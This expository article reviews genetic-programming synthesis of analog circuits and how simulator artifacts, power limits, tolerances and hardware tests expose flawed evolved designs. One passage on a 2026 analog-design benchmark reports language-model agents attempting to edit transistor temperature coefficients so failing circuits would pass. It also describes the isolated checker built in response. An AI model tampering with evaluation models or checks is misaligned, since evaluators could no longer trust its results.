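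A third rule narrowed resistor and capacitor values from ten orders of magnitude to about three. This excludes most of the femtofarad capacitors and gigaohm resistors that are hard to build. A circuit can still reach a value just outside the range by combining components, but making 100 ohms from 1-kilo-ohm resistors, for example, takes ten in parallel instead of a single resistor. The named resistors in the best amplifier from the first 2004 run span 3.8 orders of magnitude, so the limit was either loose or not yet in force. The limit did not apply to the ideal current sources.

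### Libraries of transistor groups

The search has to make several correct connections to build a current mirror from single transistors, and a half-finished mirror may bring no benefit. Koza and colleagues therefore added functions that insert a complete two-transistor group in one step. The groups were a current mirror, a mirror with a load, two voltage references and a level shifter, which moves a signal to a different steady voltage. They came from a 2001 catalog that engineers had compiled for another purpose.

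A library that includes realistic parts does not by itself remove an artifact. The 2004 amplifier still contained five ideal current sources, although current mirrors were available. An ideal source is a single part that works at any voltage, so nothing in the search favors the realistic version unless the user removes the ideal one.

The evidence that libraries save time comes mainly from Thanwa Sripramong's 2001 doctoral thesis. Koza and colleagues reproduce these figures from the thesis on their slides.

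| Library | Population | Last generation | Circuits evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10,000 | 199 or later | at least 2,000,000 |
| Yes | 5,000 | 15 | 80,000 |
| Yes | 5,000 | 17 | 90,000 |
| Yes | 5,000 | 18 | 95,000 |

The runs with a library needed less than a twentieth as many evaluations, though there is only one run without a library for comparison. Unlike Koza's five groups, Sripramong's library included a push-pull stage, the two-transistor output that engineers would use instead of the 2004 amplifier's 521-ohm resistor.

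### Current-flow analysis

In *The invention of CMOS amplifiers using genetic programming and current-flow analysis*, Sripramong and Toumazou (2002) used genetic programming to assemble CMOS transistors and some basic building blocks into new topologies. Before scoring each circuit, they used current-flow analysis to screen it with design rules that apply to any topology and to correct some of the faults found.

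A rule can apply to any topology. For example, if a node connects one main terminal of a CMOS transistor only to the gates (control terminals) of two others, steady current cannot leave through the gates. By Kirchhoff's current law, none can flow through the transistor either, so it cannot amplify. A program can detect this by following the connections, without knowing what the circuit is for. It could then repair the circuit by adding a load, whereas a fixed penalty would discard the useful parts of the design.

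Sripramong and Toumazou report a promising improvement in operational amplifier design, which they say makes automated design with genetic programming much more practical. Koza and colleagues took up the method in 2004 as one of several ways to use general knowledge about circuits. Tracing where current can flow does not limit how much flows, so this kind of check complements a supply-current limit rather than replacing it.

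### Testing at operating extremes

Checking whether an amplifier works at −40°C takes another simulation, because none of these construction rules can establish it. Conditions also interact, so they have to be tested in combination, which multiplies the number of simulations. An amplifier may work at a high temperature or with a low supply voltage, but fail when the two occur together. Koza and colleagues' slides list five conditions to vary: temperature, supply voltage, manufacturing, load and input.

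| Conditions varied | Two extremes of each | Two extremes and the nominal value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 |

An average 1997 run took two days. It would have taken about two months with 32 simulations per circuit and 16 months with 243. Changing one condition at a time would need only 11 simulations per circuit, one at nominal values and two for each of the five conditions, but it would miss interactions between conditions.

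Covering variation in component values takes even more simulations, because each part can vary separately. The cube root circuit from 1997 had 48 components, so testing every combination of high and low values would take $2^{48}$ simulations, or about 280 trillion. Engineers instead use Monte Carlo sampling, which repeats the simulation with random component values, as in the mismatch check described earlier. The published 2004 runs avoided nearly all of these extra simulations by testing extremes of only one condition, the load.

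### The case for industrial use

Trent McConaghy, who had worked for the company Analog Design Automation, suggested the amplifier problem to Koza's group. A year later, in *Genetic Programming in Industrial Analog CAD* (2005), he and Georges Gielen called the patent-quality circuits a remarkable success for artificial intelligence, but reported that nobody in industry used genetic programming to design topologies and explained why.

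The main obstacle is the cost of a failed chip. The masks used to print a circuit onto silicon can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a chip that doesn't work sends the project back to the design stage while competitors reach the market. An unfamiliar topology makes failure more likely. McConaghy and Gielen therefore estimated how long a search would take if it tested every candidate as thoroughly as a chip requires. They assumed 1,000 machines, 100 million candidates and one minute per basic simulation, which gives the following estimates.

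| Tests on every candidate | Total time |
|---|---|
| One simulation | 69 days |
| Eight combinations of temperature, supply and similar conditions | 1.5 years |
| Ten Monte Carlo samples at each combination | 15 years |
| The same, with parasitics from the chip's layout (ten times slower) | 152 years |

They considered ten samples optimistic. They also doubted that faster computers would help, because each new generation of chips needs more detailed simulation. For example, modeling the noise that travels through the silicon took 30 minutes on four processors, 120 times the effort of their basic simulation. This argument is strongest for the newest chips. The models for an older manufacturing process stay much the same, so faster computers do help there.

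The 152-year estimate also assumes that every candidate gets every test. If only the best 1% did, the total would fall to about 1.7 years, but robustness would have little effect on the search. McConaghy and Gielen treated speed as an engineering problem that better algorithms might solve.

Their second concern was what they called cheating, when a design measures well but proves useless on inspection. This is close to the definition of a simulator artifact. One example is a circuit with too many long, narrow transistors. Limiting the ratio of width to length prevents this, but someone has to notice the problem, write the constraint and rerun the search, which may then produce a design that is flawed in another way. A search that can change the topology has more ways to produce such designs than one that only adjusts component values.

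They also pointed out that familiar topologies already protect against manufacturing variation. Transistors and resistors typically vary by 10 to 20% from one chip to another, but neighboring parts on the same chip differ by only 1 to 2%. Designers therefore make the gain depend on the ratio of two neighboring parts instead of the value of one. A search that simulates only nominal values gives the same score to a design that relies on a ratio and one that relies on a single part's value.

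### Trusted blocks and the loss of novelty

McConaghy's later work built the search space from such familiar designs. *Trustworthy Genetic Programming-Based Synthesis of Analog Circuit Topologies* (McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues, 2011) presented MOJITO, a program that assembles circuits only from building blocks that experts have specified and trust. The blocks nest inside one another, and a formal grammar lists the permitted choices at each level. For instance, an amplifier might have one or two stages. Each stage would contain an input pair and a load, and the load would be one of several known arrangements.

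Five such choices with ten options each would give 100,000 circuits, and MOJITO's grammar covered more than 100,000 one- and two-stage operational amplifiers. McConaghy and colleagues report that MOJITO ran orders of magnitude faster than open-ended searches and produced circuits that were "trustworthy by construction".

That trust covers the topology but not the sizing, because badly chosen dimensions can push a well-known current mirror outside its working range. The search still needs simulations to catch this. The group's *Variation-Aware Structural Synthesis of Analog Circuits* (McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues, 2009) uses the same kind of nested blocks and also accounts for manufacturing variation.

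A search restricted to a grammar can't return a kind of stage that nobody put into the grammar, which defeats the purpose of the clean-hands approach. *Trustworthy Structural Synthesis and Expert Knowledge Extraction*, a patent application on the restricted approach, defends the restriction on the grounds that an open-ended search has to reinvent every known structure in each run. This is a good argument about efficiency, but it does not address designs outside the grammar.

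New combinations of known blocks can still be useful inventions. The group's earlier paper *Genetic Programming with Reuse of Known Designs* (McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues, 2007) includes "Novel Circuit Design" in its full title. McConaghy and Gielen had also observed that engineers usually derive new topologies from old ones, because a design is easier to trust when it resembles a known one.

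Forbidding unfamiliar stages makes more sense when they are hard to test. Testing one on a chip may require an expensive set of masks. On a circuit board with a few dozen 2N3904s, an engineer can build and measure one in an afternoon, so there is much less reason to forbid it.

### SpiceMixer

Open-ended search has continued with *SpiceMixer* (Uhlich, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025), which evolves the lines of the netlist directly instead of using program trees. It first puts each netlist into a standard order, so that parts with similar roles tend to appear in similar positions. To combine two parents, it goes down both lists together and keeps the line from the first, the second, both or neither. Mutation mixes a good netlist with a random one, keeping about 70% of the good one's lines on average. A pruning step merges two components into one.

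A year later, some of the same researchers returned to Koza's computational circuits with a program called SPECS (Gençer, Uhlich and colleagues, 2026). The two projects differ greatly in physical realism.

| | SpiceMixer | SPECS |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor models | SkyWater's models for its 130-nanometer chip process | default SPICE bipolar models |
| Analysis scored | transient | transient, with one rising input ramp |
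| Power | limited for the NAND gate and latch, not for a classifier | not limited |
| Circuits built | none | none |

For the NAND gate, SpiceMixer had to evolve a circuit that produced the correct output voltages within a power limit and then switched as fast as possible. It met the voltage and power requirements in 28 of 33 runs. The runs also compared several connection checks, similar in purpose to Koza's culling rule. All three runs without a check succeeded, as did all six that applied every check. Five of the 24 runs with a single check failed. The average score during the runs was about 0.85 both with no checks and with all of them. These results show no sign that the checks helped with this small circuit, but three runs per setting are too few to rule out a modest effect.

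A latch, which stores one bit, raised the same problem of stored charge that the NASA group had encountered. Uhlich and colleagues scored candidates over 16 nanoseconds, knowing that this might be too short to expose the problem. They simulated each winner for 1.6 milliseconds, 100,000 times as long. Even with larger time steps, the longer simulation took 100 times as many steps, so running it on every candidate would have been very slow.

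Three of SpiceMixer's four runs produced circuits with a perfect score on the short test. Two of those circuits also scored perfectly on the long test, and Uhlich and colleagues confirmed from the netlists that both were true latches. The third scored 0.000026 below the maximum of 1 on the long test. The fourth run's circuit, which had narrowly missed a perfect score on the short test, failed the long one because SPICE did not return complete data. The task was easier than designing a latch from single transistors, since the program only had to wire together ready-made inverters of fixed size.

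The classifier identifies three species of iris from four voltages that represent a flower's measurements. SpiceMixer reached 89% accuracy on 30 flowers that the search had not used. The circuit with the best training score had unstable outputs that decayed or overshot, while the one that did best on a separate validation set had much steadier outputs. Choosing the final circuit by its performance on fresh data is a remedy that adds simulations only for the finalists.

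### SPECS

SPECS starts with circuits of one component and lets them grow to at most 50. Its wiring rule tries to keep at least two component terminals at every internal node, and a cleanup step removes any node that ends up with fewer. This eliminates dangling parts before simulation. But the rule does not guarantee a path to ground, since three resistors in a ring satisfy it even if they connect to nothing else.

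Users can add their own rules. Gençer and colleagues give the example of forbidding a direct connection between a gate and a supply or ground. That rule would also exclude the common use of an always-on transistor as a load.

The program had to find circuits that compute the square, cube, square root and cube root of a voltage, each scored at 21 evenly spaced inputs. A run succeeded if every output differed from its target by no more than 5% of the largest target value, which is about 31 millivolts for the cube root. Each method had 50 runs per function, with three million simulations in each run.

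| Function | SPECS | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 100% | 84% |
| Square root | 90% | 66% |
| Cube | 92% | 84% |
| Cube root | 100% | 22% |

This is a clear advance in search, but the simulated circuits are less physically realistic than those from 2004. The default transistors store no charge, and the only other parts are resistors, so nothing in the circuit depends on time. The transient ramp therefore produces the same curve as a DC sweep and cannot show how fast the circuit responds.

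Resistors can have any value from 1 ohm to 1 gigaohm, and the supplies are +15 and −15 volts. A 1-ohm resistor between the supplies would draw 30 amperes and dissipate 900 watts without changing the score, because simulated supplies hold their voltage at any current. Gençer and colleagues have published the best netlists, so adding one line to each to report the supply current would show whether any of the winning circuits waste power like this.

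### When the designer can edit the models

An evolved circuit can only exploit a transistor model, but language-model agents that work with files can sometimes change it. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) gave such agents 50 circuit design tasks using ngspice and the SkyWater models. During the benchmark's development, a review for loopholes found attempts to alter the temperature coefficients in those models. With a small enough coefficient, a voltage reference that drifts badly could pass a temperature test.

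The benchmark's developers responded by having agents submit only their circuits, which an isolated program tests with protected copies of the models. This program rejects forbidden ideal parts and then runs between 11 and 2,083 electrical checks per task, many of them at different temperatures and supply voltages. The agents receive the specifications, which include power limits in some tasks, but have no access to the test code or the results.

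Hiding the results can lead an agent to keep editing a design that already meets every requirement. In one six-hour run, an agent had a fully compliant amplifier after three hours but kept editing, and its final version failed with 318 microvolts of noise against a limit of 300.

Another agent widened two output transistors to 4 micrometers and specified 10,000 copies of each, for a total width of 40 millimeters per transistor. This took the transistor model outside its valid range, SPICE found no operating point, and the circuit failed every check. Less extreme sizes may still pass. The tasks end at the circuit diagram, without layout or fabrication, and the developers warn that a passing design can have impractical component values, numbers of parallel transistors or area.

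## Which evolved circuits survived realistic checks

Most evolved circuits were tested only in the simulator that scored them. Some of the others were checked in a second simulation, and a few were built as working hardware. These tests catch different faults, so it matters which one a circuit has passed. Researchers have tried four checks, described below roughly in order of strength.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
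|---|---|---|
| Simulation in a second program | Voltages that depend on one program's solver or settings | Idealizations that both programs share |
| Simulation with realistic parts and tolerances | Reliance on lossless coils, unobtainable values or perfect matching | Effects missing from the improved models too |
| Compliance with power limits | Wasteful designs and overloaded parts | Whether the output is right |
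| Working hardware | Any physical effect that matters under the test conditions | Behavior under other conditions, or in other copies |

Building the circuit is the strongest check because hardware includes effects that nobody thought to simulate. But a working circuit can still have a fault that a weaker check would find. For example, an amplifier that wastes 30 milliamperes still runs without trouble from a laboratory power supply. One working copy is also weak evidence that other copies will work. At the usual 95% confidence level, it is compatible with a design of which only one copy in 20 works.

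### The MicroSim repeats

Koza's group repeated its 1997 simulations in the commercial MicroSim program. MicroSim's simulator, PSpice, began as a version of Berkeley's SPICE and then developed separately. If a circuit scored well only because of a programming error or an unlucky initial guess in one program, the other would probably produce a different result. The group continued to present its designs as successful, so the two programs' results presumably matched.

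The printed sweep range for the 96-decibel amplifier implies an impossible output of 650 volts. If the repeat simulations included this amplifier, a misprint in the range is more likely than a simulator error, because an error would require both programs to return the same false solution.

Repeating the simulations in a second program could not expose unrealistic parts. If a netlist gives a filter's coils no resistance, both programs treat them as lossless and can agree on an output that real coils would not produce. Koza's system also added 1-gigaohm resistors to floating nodes. If the group exported the netlists after that step, the second program simulated those resistors too, so the repeats could not expose their effect.

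A second simulator is a stronger check when it uses different equations from the first. SPICE exposed faults in two-thirds of the NAND/NOR gates that Žaloudek and Sekanina had evolved in their six-level simulator. PSpice and Berkeley SPICE use nearly the same component equations, so agreement between them mainly rules out numerical failure.

### Why ladder filters tolerate component errors

Filters have an advantage under the second check. In 1966, the filter designer H. J. Orchard explained why a network of coils and capacitors between two resistors tolerates errors in its components well.

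The argument starts from the power limit that caps the output of the 1997 test fixture at 1 volt. Suppose that at some frequency the output is exactly 1 volt. Making any coil or capacitor larger or smaller cannot raise the output, so a graph of output against that component's value has its peak at the design value. The slope at a peak is zero, so for a small relative error $\delta$,

$$V\approx 1-k\,\delta^2$$

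where $k$ depends on the component and the frequency. Halving the error cuts the damage to a quarter.

The seven-coil ladder reaches exactly 1 volt at about 334, 651 and 935 hertz. An error in its first coil has the following effect at 935 hertz and at the edge of the passband.

| Error in the first coil | Output at 935 Hz | Output at 1,000 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 mV | 978 mV |
| +1% | 999.96 mV | 976 mV |
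| +5% | 999.1 mV | 968 mV |
| +10% | 996.3 mV | 955 mV |

For comparison, a 5% error in the load resistor of a two-resistor divider changes a 1-volt output by 24 millivolts. The argument does not apply to the source and load resistors, because they determine the maximum power.

At 1,000 hertz, the ladder's output is below the maximum, so the slope is no longer zero, and a single coil that is 5% too large takes the output below the 970-millivolt limit. Rounding every part up by 3.7% made the same ladder fail for the same reason. The argument doesn't cover winding resistance, which removes power directly.

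The 1997 fitness measure did not test for component tolerance, but it rewarded filters whose passband output was close to 1 volt. That is the maximum with lossless parts, and near a maximum, small changes in component values barely change the output, so the search favored insensitive filters. This holds for any network of ideal coils and capacitors between the two resistors.

In the stopband, the topology matters more. A ladder weakens the signal a little at each step, so a small error in one part changes the total attenuation only slightly. In a bridged network, the signals from two paths may have to cancel each other. If each signal is 100 millivolts and one is off by 2%, 2 millivolts remain, which is twice the 1-millivolt limit.

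### Lowpass filters evolved to survive damage

In *Automated synthesis of resilient and tamper-evident analog circuits*, Kim, Wong and Lipson (2009) evolved lowpass filters meant to keep working after damage to any one component, and then built them.

The search represented damage with an extra resistor, placed either in parallel with a component to act as a partial short circuit or in series to act as a partial disconnection. It simulated each filter with the resistor at every component in turn, usually trying one or two resistor values, and scored the filter on its worst result. It used only mutation, with 20 circuits per generation for 10,000 generations.

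The fixture and the number of test frequencies matched Koza's. Errors above 10 millivolts were weighted tenfold. This threshold is stricter than Koza's 30 millivolts in the passband but much looser than his 1 millivolt in the stopband.

Before each simulation, the program merged parts of the same type that were in series or parallel. Without this step, a filter could have gained robustness by replacing one part with several copies. The program also stopped testing a new filter as soon as one result fell below the score of the worst parent. With this shortcut, the search for filters that tolerate shorts took roughly 416,000 to 646,000 simulations, depending on the resistor values tested, compared with 200,000 for an ordinary search.

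The best robust filters had about nine or ten components, no more than the ordinary ones. With 500 ohms across its most vulnerable component, the filter evolved to tolerate shorts showed 6.27% of the maximum possible degradation, measured by the area under its frequency response. The filter evolved to tolerate disconnections showed 3.52% with 2 kilo-ohms in series. The same damage badly degraded an ordinary evolved filter.

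The benefit of evolving circuits to tolerate faults is well supported for shorts but doubtful for disconnections. On Kim and colleagues' measure of robustness, where higher is better, evolving for shorts raised the average over five runs from 1.63 to 3.11. Evolving for disconnections raised it only from 1.14 to 1.23, and the 1.23 figure varied by 0.37 between runs. The best filter for disconnections also had an imperfect response when undamaged.

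In the damage tests, the robust filters also outperformed tenth-order Butterworth and Chebyshev filters and one of Koza's evolved filters. This is consistent with Orchard's argument, which concerns small errors in coils and capacitors. A 500-ohm resistor across a coil is a large change, and it absorbs power.

Kim and colleagues built the filters by replacing each evolved value with the nearest one in the standard E12 series. They made the 180- and 220-millihenry inductors from coils of 100, 15 and 10 millihenries. They then measured the output at 12 frequencies from 41 hertz to 100 kilohertz. The robust filters' measured response was similar to the simulated one.

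All four circuits that Kim and colleagues built, however, had a low-frequency output of 910 to 960 millivolts instead of 1 volt. All four would have failed Koza's specification. Kim and colleagues do not give a cause, but a total winding resistance of 83 to 198 ohms would produce this loss. Assembling one inductor from several coils makes such a resistance plausible. If the signal generator had an output resistance of 50 ohms in addition to the 1-kilo-ohm resistor, that would account for 24 millivolts of the loss.

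Two of the four circuits were "tamper-evident" filters, which the group evolved to stop working after any modification. Their performance changed as soon as standard values replaced the evolved ones. In one, the component least sensitive to damage was a coil in the simulation but a capacitor in the built circuit. Both circuits still reacted strongly to damage. They came from a similar search with similar parts, so tolerance to rounding depends on what the search rewards.

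### Amplifiers

Kim and colleagues list several groups that evolved amplifiers, and state that none of the simulation-based studies in the literature had involved building the circuits. That claim is too broad, since a group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had put an evolved logic gate on a chip in 2004. Kim and colleagues could also have missed an amplifier built on a breadboard, so it is unknown whether any evolved amplifiers had been built.

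Koza's amplifiers have only simulated results to support them. *Evolutionary experiments with a fine-grained reconfigurable architecture*, by Stoica, Keymeulen and colleagues at JPL, describes his evolved circuits as proofs of concept, simulated "without concern for a physical implementation". The 96-decibel amplifier kept most of its gain in a transient analysis, but that analysis used the same ideal transistors.

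The only amplifiers with a published power check are the two from 2004, and only the second met its supply-current requirement.

The 96-decibel amplifier has only 25 transistors, so it would be cheap to build, but testing it would take some care. Ordinary mismatch could pin the output near one of the supply voltages even if the topology can amplify. Even after an offset adjustment, a drift of 10 microvolts at the input would move the output by 0.65 volts, so a test with stronger feedback would be more informative.

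### Computational circuits and the six recent patents

Koza's cube root circuit, like the amplifier, has a repeat simulation but no published test with mismatched transistors or real parts. *Use Of Genetic Programming For Automatic Synthesis* (Streeter, Keane and Koza, 2003) describes a later project with a more practical starting point. Koza's group browsed patents issued since January 1, 2000, and evolved circuits that duplicated the function of five of them. *Routine automated synthesis of five patented analog circuits using genetic programming* (Koza, Keane and Streeter, 2004) covers the same project. A tunable filter later brought the total to six.

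| Circuit | What it does | What a realistic check would have to include |
|---|---|---|
| Balun | Turns one signal into two equal and opposite ones | Unequal parts in the two halves |
| Voltage-current converter | Delivers a current proportional to a voltage | Different loads |
| Cubic signal generator | Produces the cube of its input | Mismatched transistors |
| Register-controlled capacitor | Sets a capacitance from a stored digital number | Capacitor errors and stray capacitance |
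| High-current load | Draws a large, controlled current | Current and heat in each transistor |
| Tunable filter | Filters at an adjustable frequency | Component errors and noise |

The group tested these circuits by simulating their function, and all of its full runs succeeded by that standard. Those runs did not remove circuits that drew excessive current, so a circuit with a satisfactory score could still use too much power.

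The omission matters most for the high-current load. Because the load is meant to draw a large current, the check has to limit the current through each transistor rather than the total. Suppose the load must draw 5 amperes from a 1-volt supply. It would need at least 25 small transistors rated for 200 milliamperes each to carry that current safely, but in SPICE a single transistor could carry all of it because simulated transistors have no current rating.

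The register-controlled capacitor shows how much ordinary tolerances can matter. A simple design with a four-bit register switches in capacitors of 1, 2, 4 and 8 units. Going from 7 to 8 turns off the three smaller ones and turns on the largest. If the largest is 12.5% too small, it supplies 7 units, and the capacitance does not change. The step would be perfect in SPICE, because every capacitor in a netlist has exactly its stated value.

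Streeter and colleagues compared an evolved circuit with the patented cubic signal generator in the same simulator, using ideal parts for both. Such a comparison can favor the evolved circuit. An engineer's design may include components that protect it against heat, mismatch or a varying supply. In a simulation without these problems, those components have no benefit and may reduce accuracy or gain, so an evolved circuit can score better by leaving out protection that the patented circuit needs in use. The project is evidence that evolution can reproduce the function of recent inventions in simulation, but it did not test the evolved circuits' practical merits.

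### From SPICE to transistor chips, and back

JPL used a chip called the Programmable Transistor Array to test the step from simulation to hardware directly. One module has eight CMOS transistors and 24 electronic switches, so a circuit is defined by a string of 24 bits, with about 16.8 million possible strings. A search can evaluate the same string in SPICE or on the chip.

Stoica's *Toward Evolvable Hardware Chips* describes a search for a computational circuit whose output current rises and then falls as the input voltage increases, with a Gaussian curve as the target. Searches in SPICE found several solutions, including the one a human designer had produced. Searches on the chip also succeeded.

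Of the circuits tested, only the human design worked both in SPICE and on the chip. The circuits evolved in SPICE failed on the chip, and those evolved on the chip did not give a Gaussian curve in SPICE. Stoica tested only a few solutions and notes that others might work in both.

The switches are the likely cause. An open switch on the chip has a finite resistance of megohms or gigaohms, and a closed one has tens of ohms. Some of the SPICE-evolved circuits had transistors with no closed connection to their gates. A CMOS gate draws so little current that leakage through an open switch can determine its voltage. SPICE treated each switch as a plain resistor, but the physical switches were made of transistors, whose leakage does not follow Ohm's law. These circuits therefore depended on a part of the model that was only approximate.

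In the fine-grained architecture experiments on the Gaussian circuit and a logic inverter, Stoica and colleagues report that only a fraction of the solutions evolved in simulation worked on the chip. Circuits evolved on the chip kept working when the group moved them to other chips of the same design.

Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen's *Mixtrinsic Evolution* (2000) describes a later experiment to evolve an AND gate, whose output should be high only when both inputs are. It reports about 20 searches in SPICE and about 20 on the chip, each with 30 circuits for 30 generations. Of the two best gates from the final generation of a SPICE search, the higher-scoring one failed on the chip and the other worked. A gate evolved on the chip failed in SPICE. These examples show that transfer between SPICE and the chip can fail in either direction, but not how often it does.

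Mixtrinsic evolution tests candidates both in SPICE and on the chip within one search. In one version, every candidate is tested on both, and its fitness is the average of the two scores. In the other, each candidate has a 50% chance of being assigned to either, and the choice changes over the generations. A circuit that works only in SPICE might be assigned there once, but the chance of five successive assignments to SPICE is one in 32.

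The group ran five searches with each version. In every search, the best six circuits of the last generation responded similarly in SPICE and on the chip. The method needs a reconfigurable chip, and it cannot expose a fault that appears in neither the SPICE tests nor the chip tests. For example, if every test uses pulses of a few milliseconds, a gate that loses its output after several seconds can pass in both.

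Stoica and colleagues also tried giving high scores to circuits that worked on the chip but failed in SPICE. Their preliminary runs produced such circuits. This suggests that circuits that behave differently in SPICE and on the chip are not hard to find, although an ordinary search does not reward that difference.

Four years later, the JPL group showed that a search in simulation alone could produce a working chip. The group's compact gate acts as a NAND gate with a 3.3-volt supply and a NOR gate with 1.8 volts. The search used the long transient test, the full input sequence and the restricted input connections described earlier.

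Stoica and colleagues used a simplified transistor model during the search. They then simulated the winning gate with the manufacturer's more complete model, with parameters for another fabrication process, and at different supply voltages and temperatures. The gate passed, so they had it made in a 0.5-micrometer CMOS process. The fabricated gate's behavior matched the simulations very well for all the input sequences.

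They called this the first silicon validation of an evolved circuit. A logic gate has an easier task than an amplifier because it only has to keep its output on the correct side of a wide margin. An error of 100 millivolts matters little in a 3.3-volt gate but would ruin the output of a cube-root circuit. Still, the contrast with the Gaussian circuit suggests that the search can succeed without hardware when the model matches the chip well and the tests cover the intended use.

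### An evolved chaotic circuit on a breadboard

Chua's circuit is a simple electronic circuit that produces chaos, a signal that never settles or repeats. It has two capacitors, a coil, a resistor and a nonlinear part called Chua's diode. Over part of its range, the diode delivers more current as the voltage across it rises, whereas an ordinary resistor absorbs more. Engineers usually build the diode from operational amplifiers and resistors.

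Rák, Gandhi and Cserey (2009), in *Chua's Circuit Topology Evolution Using Genetic Algorithm*, evolved new versions of Chua's diode in SPICE and built one of them. Their search started from a rough version of the desired circuit and changed the resistors between its nodes. It compared the simulated current-voltage curve with the ideal one at 1,000 to 2,000 points, leaving much smaller gaps than the 21 points in Koza's computational problems. About 63% of 22 runs succeeded, and the search produced more than a dozen designs that worked in simulation.

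The group built one of these circuits on a breadboard with TL074CN operational amplifiers, a common commercial type. An oscilloscope showed the intended current-voltage curve and the double-scroll pattern typical of Chua's circuit. Comparing the waveforms more closely would have been pointless, because in a chaotic circuit a tiny difference at the start soon produces a different signal.

Several choices probably helped. The SPICE models represented actual commercial devices, and the amplifiers inside them were human designs that already worked. Any evolved resistance below 1 ohm became a plain wire, and new resistors were at most 200 kilo-ohms. The evolved part contained no coils. Rák and colleagues also found that shortening the evolved values from six decimal places barely changed the curve. They did not report a power limit, and apart from one working breadboard, the designs remain untested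 in hardware.

### The record so far

In the table below, "not reported" means that the published accounts discussed here give no result for a check, not that the circuit failed it. Koza's group wanted to know whether evolution could find circuits at all, which it could study without building any. Some of its untested circuits may work well. The passes also call for some caution, because researchers are more likely to publish a breadboard circuit that works than one that doesn't.

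| Circuit | Second program | Realistic parts and tolerances | Power limits | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koza's lowpass filters, 1997 | passed | not reported | no supply | not reported |
| Koza's 96-decibel amplifier, 1997 | passed | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Koza's cube root circuit, 1997 | passed | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Amplifier from the first 2004 run | not reported | not reported | failed | not reported |
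| Amplifier from the second 2004 run | not reported | not reported | passed for supply current | not reported |
| Six circuits based on recent patents | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Khalifa and Horrocks's filters | not reported | passed for standard values | no supply | not reported |
| Kim and colleagues' robust filters | not reported | passed for standard values | no supply | passed, but with 4 to 9% less output than simulated |
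| Forsten's inverter | not reported | not reported | failed | not reported |
| Žaloudek and Sekanina's NAND/NOR gates | 33 of 100 passed | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| SpiceMixer's NAND gates | not reported | not reported | 28 of 33 runs passed | not reported |
| JPL's Gaussian circuits from SPICE | not reported | not reported | not reported | failed, except the rediscovered human design |
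| JPL's best-scoring AND gate from SPICE | not reported | not reported | not reported | failed |
| JPL's mixtrinsic AND gates | not reported | not reported | not reported | passed |
| JPL's NAND/NOR gate, 2004 | not reported | passed | not reported | passed |
| Rák and colleagues' Chua's circuit | not reported | passed with models of commercial parts | not reported | passed |
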